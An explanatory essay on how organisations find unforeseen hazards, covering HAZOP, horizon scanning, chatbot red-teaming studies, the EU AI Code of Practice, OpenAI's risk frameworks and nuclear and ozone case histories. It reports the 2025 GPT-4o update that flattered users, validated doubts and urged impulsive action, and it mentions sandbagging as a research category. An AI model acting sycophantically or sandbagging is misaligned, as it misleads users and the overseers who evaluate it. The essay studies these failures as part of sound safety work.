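A list of faulty parts would miss the kind of risk in the last row, because the boiler, the flue and the fan can all be in perfect order and still be dangerous when run together. The word "reverse" prompted the team to ask how fumes could flow the wrong way, and someone who understood ventilation could answer, so nobody had to list "extractor fan pulls fumes down the flue" beforehand.

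The guide words are predefined categories, but they generate possibilities rather than list them. Seven guide words applied to four properties in each of ten sections give 280 questions. A fixed structure can therefore widen a search, much as Sibbald's checklist of features to examine helped doctors find errors that were not listed on it. Many of the questions will be meaningless (a temperature cannot run in reverse, for example), and a tired team may start ticking them off without thinking.

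The method also depends on how the team describes the system. If the drawing shows the boiler and the flue but not the fan, the team may never connect the fan to either. Looking for departures from the design draws attention away from harm that occurs when everything works as intended, such as hearing loss from a properly running machine. And the prompt "reverse" is useless to people who don't know enough about ventilation to answer it.

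The business students wrote longer lists when given headings, but their coverage was no better, so a long HAZOP report doesn't prove that the search was thorough. Guide words are more specific than headings like "personal costs" and may work better, but to show this, someone would have to compare teams with and without guide words on a plant whose faults the organisers already knew.

### Horizon scanning and checking it later

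Guide words work only on a system that somebody can draw. For changes outside that system, organisations use horizon scanning, in which a team regularly reads a wide range of sources for early signs of new risks. Members propose candidate risks, and the team removes duplicates, scores the rest for likelihood and importance, and publishes a short list. The organisation can then watch or prepare for those developments.

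The list covers future developments, so a team can check years later what it caught. For example, a team might have listed 20 developments in 2016, of which six (30%) had happened by 2026. An outside panel that has not seen the list then names 15 developments that turned out to matter, including the same six, so the team's coverage was 40%. A list of 60 developments might have caught nine of the 15, raising coverage to 60%, but only 15% of its entries would have come true. Somebody has to read every entry, so which list is better depends on how much attention the organisation can spare.

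The percentages make such checks look more objective than they are. A vague entry like "new threats from biotechnology" will match almost anything that happens. A specific warning that led people to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm. The outside panel also has to judge what mattered without hindsight bias.

People scanning for risks may also consider only what already seems plausible. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which Sanchez and colleagues found that researchers studying the future of human–computer interaction rarely looked 10 to 50 years ahead, paid little attention to early or speculative technologies, and seldom followed effects from one part of society to another.

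### Language models as extra participants

Fröhling and colleagues tried to widen the search for risks with language models. They used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people write a new development at the centre of a page and repeatedly ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" Someone might start with a talking toy that answers children's questions. They might then suppose that children will ask the toy instead of their parents, and that parents will therefore know less about what worries their children. Like a guide word, the question prompts people to think of possibilities without suggesting specific ones.

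The researchers chose four uses of AI at different stages of development: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers. Each session used six copies of a model, each with a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The copies worked separately for three rounds. The researchers ran 30 sessions for each use and ended up with 103 distinct risks that could affect society widely. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in Futures Wheels, some with an AI assistant, and produced 89 risks.

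Experts identified fewer risks than the models, and theirs were usually narrower in scope, but raters judged them more likely. Laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns. In at least one group of risks from human participants, only 24% counted as systemic, meaning the harm could spread widely through society. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using models for breadth and people for judgement.

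The comparison has some weaknesses. One panel of 170 experts rated the models' risks and a different panel of 120 rated the humans', so part of the difference could come from the raters. A risk that affects all of society isn't necessarily more real than one that affects a single family, and it may be less likely. The models' list was also incomplete. Seven senior specialists looked at 85 of its risks, covering every use except the chatbot companion, and added 19 new ones, so the list lacked at least 18% of the combined 104.

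Repeating the sessions did not close such gaps. The number of distinct risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 of the 30 sessions, and the mix of political, economic, social and other topics hardly changed between sessions. Environmental harm was almost completely absent with all three models tested. A plateau can mean that the sessions have found nearly everything or that they all miss the same risks, and the near absence of environmental harm suggests the second. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but a stronger model could still be repetitive.

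This matters most if many organisations ask the same model. Suppose ten restaurant managers work alone, and each lists the same ten common hazards and two that no other manager thinks of. Each list has 12 hazards, and together the lists cover 30. With a model's help, all ten managers might list the same 18 hazards, and five managers might each add one that nobody else lists. Every list would then be longer, but together they would cover only 23 hazards. An inspector comparing individual lists would see the improvement but not the overall drop of seven hazards.

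The numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Ferrer i Picó and colleagues in which adding generative AI to scenario writing helped diversify perspectives and stimulate debate. The effect may depend on whether people list risks before or after consulting the model, as it may with a checklist. A manager who writes her own list first keeps the two hazards that only she would have noticed, and can still use the model's 18.

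Expert ratings cannot show which of the 103 risks are real. For one of the four uses, chatbot companions, researchers could also compare the models' and the experts' lists with harms that users have actually suffered, because millions of people already talk to these chatbots. No such record exists for the assisted-dying app, which is only a concept.

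## Red teaming and open-ended testing of AI systems

Once a chatbot is working, its developer can look for risks by using it as well as by imagining them. Red teaming means assigning people to look for failures in a plan or system by acting as an adversary or a difficult user. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy, and intelligence agencies adopted the idea to challenge their own analysts' conclusions. At an AI company, red teamers talk to a model and try to make it do something harmful, and other people judge whether they succeeded.

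Red teaming, like a premortem, makes criticism part of someone's job, so the critic may not believe her own arguments, and colleagues who know this may find them easy to dismiss. A real dissenter has more reason to keep looking for evidence but may be afraid to speak up. An experiment could compare the two by having the same person raise the same objections in many groups, telling only half the groups that she is playing a role, and counting the new problems each group then finds. AI companies can also draw on real dissent, because employees who use a new model before its release form their own opinions of it.

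### Telling testers what to look for

A developer can give red teamers a list of harms to look for or let them explore. A list may keep them from noticing other harms, but letting them explore does not guarantee variety. People who separately guessed a student's major tended to think of the same majors, and testers who choose their own targets may likewise keep finding the same failures. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) add in *STAR* that testers drift towards failures that are familiar or easy to trigger, especially if the company rewards them for finding easily recognised harms.

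Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to keep testers from clustering on the same problems by generating their instructions automatically. Each instruction randomly combined up to five elements: a rule for the tester to make the model break, how hard to push, a use of the model, such as looking up information, a topic of the tester's choice, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. This method resembles the use of guide words in HAZOP. In January 2024, 225 testers following these instructions held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot.

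Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with two earlier collections whose testers had more open-ended instructions. One came from the AI company Anthropic and the other from an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also included real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them by similarity into 20 topics. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

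| Topic | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit content | 2% | 16% | 2% | 5% |
| Refusals and AI training | 1% | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 13% | 1% |
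| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |
| **Source's three largest topics together** | **56%** | **52%** | **43%** | **55%** |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage than structured ones, but the counts support a weaker claim. STAR's three largest topics made up a larger share of its conversations than the top three did in either open-ended collection, and the DEF CON conversations were the most spread out. But STAR's testers concentrated on bias and medicine because they were instructed to, while the other testers clustered in areas the organisers had not singled out. The study also compared existing collections rather than running a controlled experiment, so differences between the testers, models and events may explain much of the pattern.

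The users' column shows a more troubling gap in both approaches. Nearly half of the flagged conversations (49%) were about advice, about images and software, or about something the chatbot could not respond to, but those topics made up only 1.3% of STAR's conversations and less than 1% of the other two collections. Some of the gap arises because STAR's testers could not upload files, and because many users were probably complaining about useless answers, not dangerous ones. But testers at DEF CON and Anthropic had more freedom to ask for advice, and hardly any did. People who set out to attack a chatbot apparently don't think of using it the way its customers do.

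Structured instructions helped the researchers find a pattern that free exploration could easily have missed. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. The researchers could see this because they had tested many combinations of race and gender and recorded each one. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten rules, eight groups and five uses make 400 combinations, so 8,000 conversations would leave only 20 for each. Weidinger and colleagues also concede that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such tight instructions, and suggest giving them the instructions as starting points.

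To compare structured and open-ended testing properly, a developer would randomly assign testers from one pool to work either from a list of predefined failure categories or with open-ended instructions. Both groups would test the same model for the same number of hours. The developer would then count the distinct failures each group found, counting those outside the list separately. A few months after release, the developer could check which group's findings better matched the problems users had reported.

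### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

Testers can also find a failure that the company then discards because the people judging it disagree. In the STAR study, two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale. Weidinger and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and at 0.47 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Raters disagreed about whether a story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules or was acceptable as fiction, and about whether to blame the chatbot for a harmful answer or the tester who had tricked it.

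The raters' backgrounds also mattered. Raters who belonged to the group under attack judged that the chatbot had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper gives two combined figures for outsiders, 30% and 39%, so the separate ones are more reliable.) By contrast, testers who belonged to the group were not significantly better at provoking failures than other testers.

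A company that counts only the failures most raters agree on may miss those that only the affected people recognise. When two raters disagreed by a wide margin, the researchers showed both raters' written reasons to a third person, who added a rating and an explanation, and they kept all three ratings. The third person usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, and often identified exactly what the raters disagreed about, such as whether a story can "promote" hatred.

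### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare harm could have reached many of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing.

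OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's process included red teaming for the most advanced models and for risky new products, but the company mentions none for this update.

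Experienced OpenAI staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no score to weigh against the good results from its other tests. Although a few testers were uneasy, the company released the update, largely because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

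The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured success partly by users' ratings, and users tend to like agreeable answers. The update had also partly trained the model on the same kind of ratings, through a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

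OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, some of its researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on chatbots, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy by name. Yet the company did not specifically test for it before a release. People who explored the model without a predefined list of risks did notice something that made them uneasy, but OpenAI gave more weight to metrics that measured other things. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, considers the company's biggest mistake to be putting the results of automated tests and A/B tests above the testers' concerns.

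That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had objected to eight out of 20 updates and only one of those eight had gone badly, blocking every update they disliked would have delayed seven good ones. But besides releasing or blocking the update, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and written a quick test based on those.

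Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase. The sycophancy tests should catch a similar update, but only the volunteers and hands-on testers are likely to notice a fault that nobody has written a test for.

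### The European Code's list and its open-ended clause

OpenAI chose these changes and could reverse them. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

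The Code combines a fixed list with a duty to look further. Every company that signs must assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The company must also compile its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives about 20 examples to draw on, including risks to mental health, the environment and non-human welfare. The company must consider past incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models, and can consult experts and members of the public. It then decides which of these risks are systemic.

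*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and identified 13 categories of systemic risk. The Code's four specified risks correspond to roughly five of them. Most of the other eight, such as discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power, appear among the Code's examples. The drafters therefore knew of these risks but left each company to judge whether its model posed them.

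The part of the Code on testing models requires tests to include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Read literally, this applies to each risk that the company has already identified. If a tester exploring a model's hacking abilities notices that it flatters everyone, she has found something outside the risk she was studying. Somebody would then have to feed her observation into the earlier step, where the company compiles its list of risks. The Code allows for this, because that step requires companies to consider relevant information about the model, but a busy testing team could easily fail to pass the observation on.

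The Code does not set a minimum number of hours or testers for open-ended testing. It names red teaming and simulations among the acceptable methods of testing in general. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework for companies, with sections on exploratory evaluation, open-ended red teaming and integrating the findings. A company could meet the clause by following this framework or a similar one.

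The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already found safe. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. These evaluators are closer to real dissenters than a company's own red team, because they can look for whatever worries them and publish what they find.

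Companies nevertheless have a reason to keep their own lists short. For every systemic risk a company identifies, it must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, so each additional risk creates a lot of extra work. The European Commission's text reduces this burden a little. Companies must define measurable levels of danger for the four specified risks, but they may use different criteria for other risks if measurable levels would not be suitable. A company can therefore report a risk that it doesn't yet know how to measure, but the looser criteria also make it easier to declare such a risk acceptable.

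Even a conscientious company following the Code might not have found GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and accidental flattery doesn't fit this description well. The Code includes risks to public mental health among its examples for the wider search, but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also flatter people.

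### How OpenAI's list changed

OpenAI adopted a list with an open-ended clause before the Code existed. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) names four categories of catastrophic risk and describes the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The company chose these four as a minimal set of warning signs for any catastrophe it "could reasonably envision". It promised to search continuously for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge", or "unknown unknowns", by following research, monitoring misuse of its models and regularly considering whether to add a category.

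OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, came out ten days before the company finished releasing the GPT-4o update. It has no separate section on unknown unknowns. Instead, OpenAI says it will review its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. To get onto the main list, a risk must now meet five criteria:

1. Someone can identify a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
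2. OpenAI can measure the relevant capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would not have been possible in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The first two criteria exclude hazards that nobody understands yet, because these have no known route to harm and no test. OpenAI partly makes up for this with five "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. One of these is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. The research categories make room for partly understood risks, but somebody still has to think of a risk before it can be included.

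The last criterion tends to exclude harms that build up slowly. A chatbot that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of its 500 million users would harm 5,000 people, enough to count as severe. But it would harm them one at a time, and the company could argue that it would notice and fix the problem along the way.

| Document | Named risks | Provision for other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Continuous search for "unknown unknowns" |
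| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Periodic review and five research categories |
| European Commission, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Company's own list of other systemic risks; open-ended testing |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | The same four as the European Commission | General assessment drawing on research, outside experts and official guidance |

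The second version also dropped persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or get them to act against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its usage policies and on investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond but objects that this doesn't excuse OpenAI, and regrets the loss of a category that other companies' frameworks lacked. The old category was about a model's power to change people's minds, so a test for it would probably not have detected the problem with the sycophantic update later that month, which was that the model agreed with people too much.

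A year later, the European list, written by outsiders, made OpenAI address harmful manipulation, a risk that the company's own criteria had removed. OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company complies with European and Californian law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation but describes the company's approach to it as "exploratory". It sets out three levels of danger for each of the other three risks and none for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable levels for all four. OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The document is a public summary, so the full version that the Code requires OpenAI to give the EU's AI Office may go further.

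The same document gives the public little information about OpenAI's wider search for risks. It describes a general process for identifying them, then names only the four that the Code specifies. OpenAI may have looked for others and found none that qualified, or it may have reported some to the AI Office and left them out of the summary. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which suits attacks and accidents better than harm that accumulates across many users.

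Other companies concentrate on similar risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that leading developers typically assess weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin also considers gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk to be credible catastrophic threats. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments now include systematic risk identification.

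### What fixed lists are good for

Naming a risk and setting a threshold for it can lead a company to act before it is sure the threshold has been reached. In August 2026, OpenAI saw large advances in coding and cybersecurity while testing Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. OpenAI announced this the day after reaching that conclusion. One example of the level in the 2025 version of the framework is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework also commits OpenAI to halting development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders could therefore look up this commitment and ask whether OpenAI was keeping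 it.

Testers' doubts about GPT-4o had no comparable effect. There was no threshold for a model that felt slightly off, so the testers would have had to show that something was wrong. With Astra, OpenAI assumed the model was potentially dangerous until it could show otherwise. The list of categories may not fully explain this difference, because a model that can break into critical systems is more alarming than one that flatters people, and by 2026 OpenAI had already been through the GPT-4o episode. Two cases that the company chose to describe also aren't enough to estimate what share of failures fall inside its categories.

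Fixed lists also make results comparable. If a developer runs the same cybersecurity tests every six months, it can see how fast the danger is growing, and a regulator can compare companies that run the same tests. Open-ended testing is harder to compare. If one team reports 30 problems and another reports 10, the first team may have tested a worse model or may be better at testing. Weidinger and colleagues give this as a reason to use structured instructions, which different teams can reuse.

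Enforcement depends on lists even more. A regulator can easily establish that a company did not test for cyberattacks, but would struggle to prove that it did not look hard enough for risks nobody had named. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where the 22 experts had no objective standard for how many scenarios an assessment must cover. The paper suggests that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. If a company's scenarios add up to a 2% chance of disaster, the true risk is at least 2%, provided the estimates are right. That may be enough to stop a release, but a low total would not show that the release is safe.

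Lists also go out of date. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommend reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. They also want the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, because at present "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". The unit could propose new risks for the list, which would then get the thresholds and tests that only listed risks have.

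Until then, the AI Office can at least check how companies search for risks. The Code requires companies to tell the office how they identified other risks and to supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The office could also ask how many hours testers spent exploring without a target, what they noticed that fitted no category, and what the company did about it. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to report the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off and explain why it released the update anyway.

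## Hazards that nobody thought of

The people who tried out the GPT-4o update sensed a problem before they could name it. Assessors often get no such hint. After an accident, they may say that nobody could have foreseen it, which is sometimes true, but in other cases someone they never asked had foreseen it.

A hazard can be missing from an assessment for four different reasons:

- Somebody knows about it, but it is not on the list. The restaurant's cleaner has noticed fumes in the storeroom, and nobody has asked her.
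- People know the parts but have not put them together. One engineer understands the boiler flue and another understands the new extractor fan, and they have never met.
- People can imagine it but have no evidence either way. A cook wonders whether a new pan coating gives off harmful fumes, which nobody has tested.
- Nobody has the concepts to describe it. A cook in 1800 could not have listed salmonella.

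The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use "limited awareness" for everything from absent-mindedness to missing concepts. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in a decision without further evidence or reflection. They think the line between forgetting something and lacking the concept is far from sharp. In either case, the decision-maker leaves the possibility out. The difference matters a great deal to someone organising an elicitation, because a forgotten hazard may come up after five minutes of asking the cleaner, but no question would have led a cook in 1800 to name salmonella, a concept that did not yet exist.

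### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Its analysts were the first to combine fault trees with event trees for a whole reactor. An event tree starts from one fault and branches according to whether each safety system then works. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the official Stephen Hanauer had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

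The Commission later asked outsiders to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, put the possible underestimate at less than a factor of four and considered the figures most likely "quite pessimistic".

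The reviewers accepted that no set of fault trees can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether the analysts had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found such an omission in the three years since publication. Some reviewers concluded that missing accident sequences would raise the total risk by a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever justify confidence in a risk estimate far below the limit set by experience.

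That limit is useful because a record of past operation covers every cause of meltdown, including causes nobody has listed. But only a very long record can support a very low estimate. If reactors had a 1% chance of melting down each year, the chance of seeing no meltdown in 300 reactor-years would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 reactor-years without a meltdown are good evidence against a rate much above 1%. The study estimated a rate of about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to support it equally well.

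The analysts also had to estimate the effect of connections between faults that nobody had worked out. In one calculation, three neighbouring control rods each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred comes from something that disables all three together, the chance is 1 in a million. The analysts used the geometric mean of these figures, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", and preferred to state only an upper and a lower bound.

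A wider elicitation could have improved some parts of the study. Critics had already argued that the analysts dismissed fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people too easily, and the reviewers were inclined to agree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979) that the original peer review had been inadequate. However, no expert could have supplied the missing number for the control rods, because nobody knew how often a hidden common cause would occur.

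### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry fire broke out on 22 March 1975, some months before the final version of the study appeared, and damaged all the emergency cooling systems at once. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam packed around some cables. Seven of the eleven valves that controlled the reactor's pressure failed early on, and the other four after five and a half hours. The only source of cooling water was then a pump meant for another job and too small to cope for long. The staff improvised and repaired the valves in time.

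Whoever wrote the plant's design rules had foreseen this hazard. The rules required the cables of duplicate safety systems to run apart so that a fire in one place could not disable them all, but Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had violated them. The combination of a candle, some foam and a bundle of cables seems unpredictable at first only because each is harmless separately. Even so, readers of the Reactor Safety Study would not have learned that fire was an important way for an accident to start.

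If the analysts had asked fire engineers what could disable several safety systems together, the engineers would probably have mentioned cables. They would not have told the analysts that this plant had broken the rule, because somebody could discover that only by inspecting the plant. The Commission appointed a group to draw lessons from the fire, and the group published them in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976).

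The study's analysts added a calculation about the fire to estimate how likely the last four valves were to have failed sooner, when the reactor needed more cooling. They assumed that the valves failed at random and arrived at 63%. In fact the valves failed because the staff had used them so often that their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car travel 250 miles on one tank of petrol and giving it a 15% chance of travelling 500 on the next.

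They were more optimistic about listing the causes that can disable many systems at once. They named eight, including fires, earthquakes, floods, massive electrical failures and acts of violence, and thought engineers already knew most of them. A plant that keeps fires small has some protection against every sequence of events a fire could start, including those no analyst has diagrammed. In this case, designing against a few broad categories of causes protects against combinations that a longer, more detailed list would miss.

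The DC-10 airliner is a better example of known parts combining in an unforeseen way. Slovic and colleagues report that its designers had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Engineers understood cargo doors, air pressure and control cables well. Applying a guide word such as "less" to the pressure in the hold might have led people who knew about each of these to discover the connection.

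### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

The Reactor Safety Study had largely foreseen the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. It had concluded that small leaks, disturbances during normal running and human errors were important contributors to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission had not adequately changed its research and regulation to reflect that conclusion.

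Some engineers even knew the details. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power, and there was no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned his colleagues in writing, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

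A better elicitation could therefore have identified the hazard, as the engineer already had in his or her memo. This might not have helped, because the people who received the warning did not act on it in time. Interviewing operators might have helped more, since they could have described how confusing the control panel was.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. They replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. A panel of experts in 1928 could have checked them against every recognised hazard of a refrigerant and approved them. Scientists knew that the ozone layer existed, but they did not understand the chemistry of the upper atmosphere well enough to suspect that a gas could be dangerous because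 it was so stable.

By the early 1970s, the evidence needed to identify CFCs as a threat to ozone already existed. The chemist James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, though he judged in 1973 that they presented no conceivable hazard. Other scientists were studying how small amounts of certain gases could destroy ozone. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland connected the two subjects. CFCs drift up unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Specialists might have identified the hazard a few years earlier through elicitation, if somebody had brought the right ones together and asked where the gases end up. Rowland had asked himself much the same question after hearing of Lovelock's measurements.

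In the decade before 1985, ozone depletion was a conceivable hazard with little direct evidence. Experts could have given probabilities for it, and the models of the time predicted a loss of several per cent over many decades. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form over Antarctica. People had worried about the chemicals responsible for ten years without imagining their most dramatic effect.

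Better elicitation would almost certainly have failed to find the danger in 1928. It would have had a reasonable chance in 1972, and in 1980 it would have identified the general hazard but not the ozone hole.

### Comparing the lists of two teams

An assessor cannot count hazards that nobody has named, but she can estimate their number from how much separate searches overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many in the next catch have marks.

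Suppose two teams inspect a kitchen separately. One finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 are half of everything, so the kitchen has 30. In general,

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both,

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25, so about five are missing.

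If both teams read the same checklist before they start, they might again find 20 and 15 hazards but have 14 in common. The estimated total would then fall to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21, which is also the number the teams found between them. No hazards would seem to be missing, although each team found the same number as before and together they found four fewer.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The second assumption fails even without a checklist. Suppose a kitchen has 20 obvious hazards, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 20 hazards, and 16.4 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of 24.4 and the teams have found 23.6 between them, so they seem to have missed one hazard at most, although they have missed more than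 16.

A hazard that people lack the concepts to describe at the time is an extreme case of this. Neither team can find it, so it doesn't change the length of their lists or the overlap between them. The estimate is therefore the same whether there are no such hazards or a hundred.

Capture-recapture can also overestimate. If one team inspects the kitchen and the other inspects the cellar, their lists will overlap little because they looked in different places. With only four hazards in common, the method would estimate a total of 75. A low estimate of missing hazards is poor evidence that a search was thorough, but teams that searched the same ground have good reason to keep looking if the estimate is high.

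### Hazards that only one person mentions

Another method works with any number of people. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

If eight staff members list hazards separately and make 60 mentions in all, and 12 hazards each appear on only one person's list, the chance that the next mention will be new is about 12/60, or 20%. This is because any of the 60 mentions could have come last, and it would have been new if nobody else had made it, which is true of 12 of them.

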